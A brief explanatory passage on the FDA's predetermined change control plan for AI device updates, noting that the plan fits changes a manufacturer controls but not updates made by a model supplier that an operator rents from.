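The FDA allows a "predetermined change control plan" for AI products that it does regulate as devices. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan before the product goes on sale. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The plan suits updates that a manufacturer controls, but an operator that rents its model from a supplier may not know what the supplier will change next.
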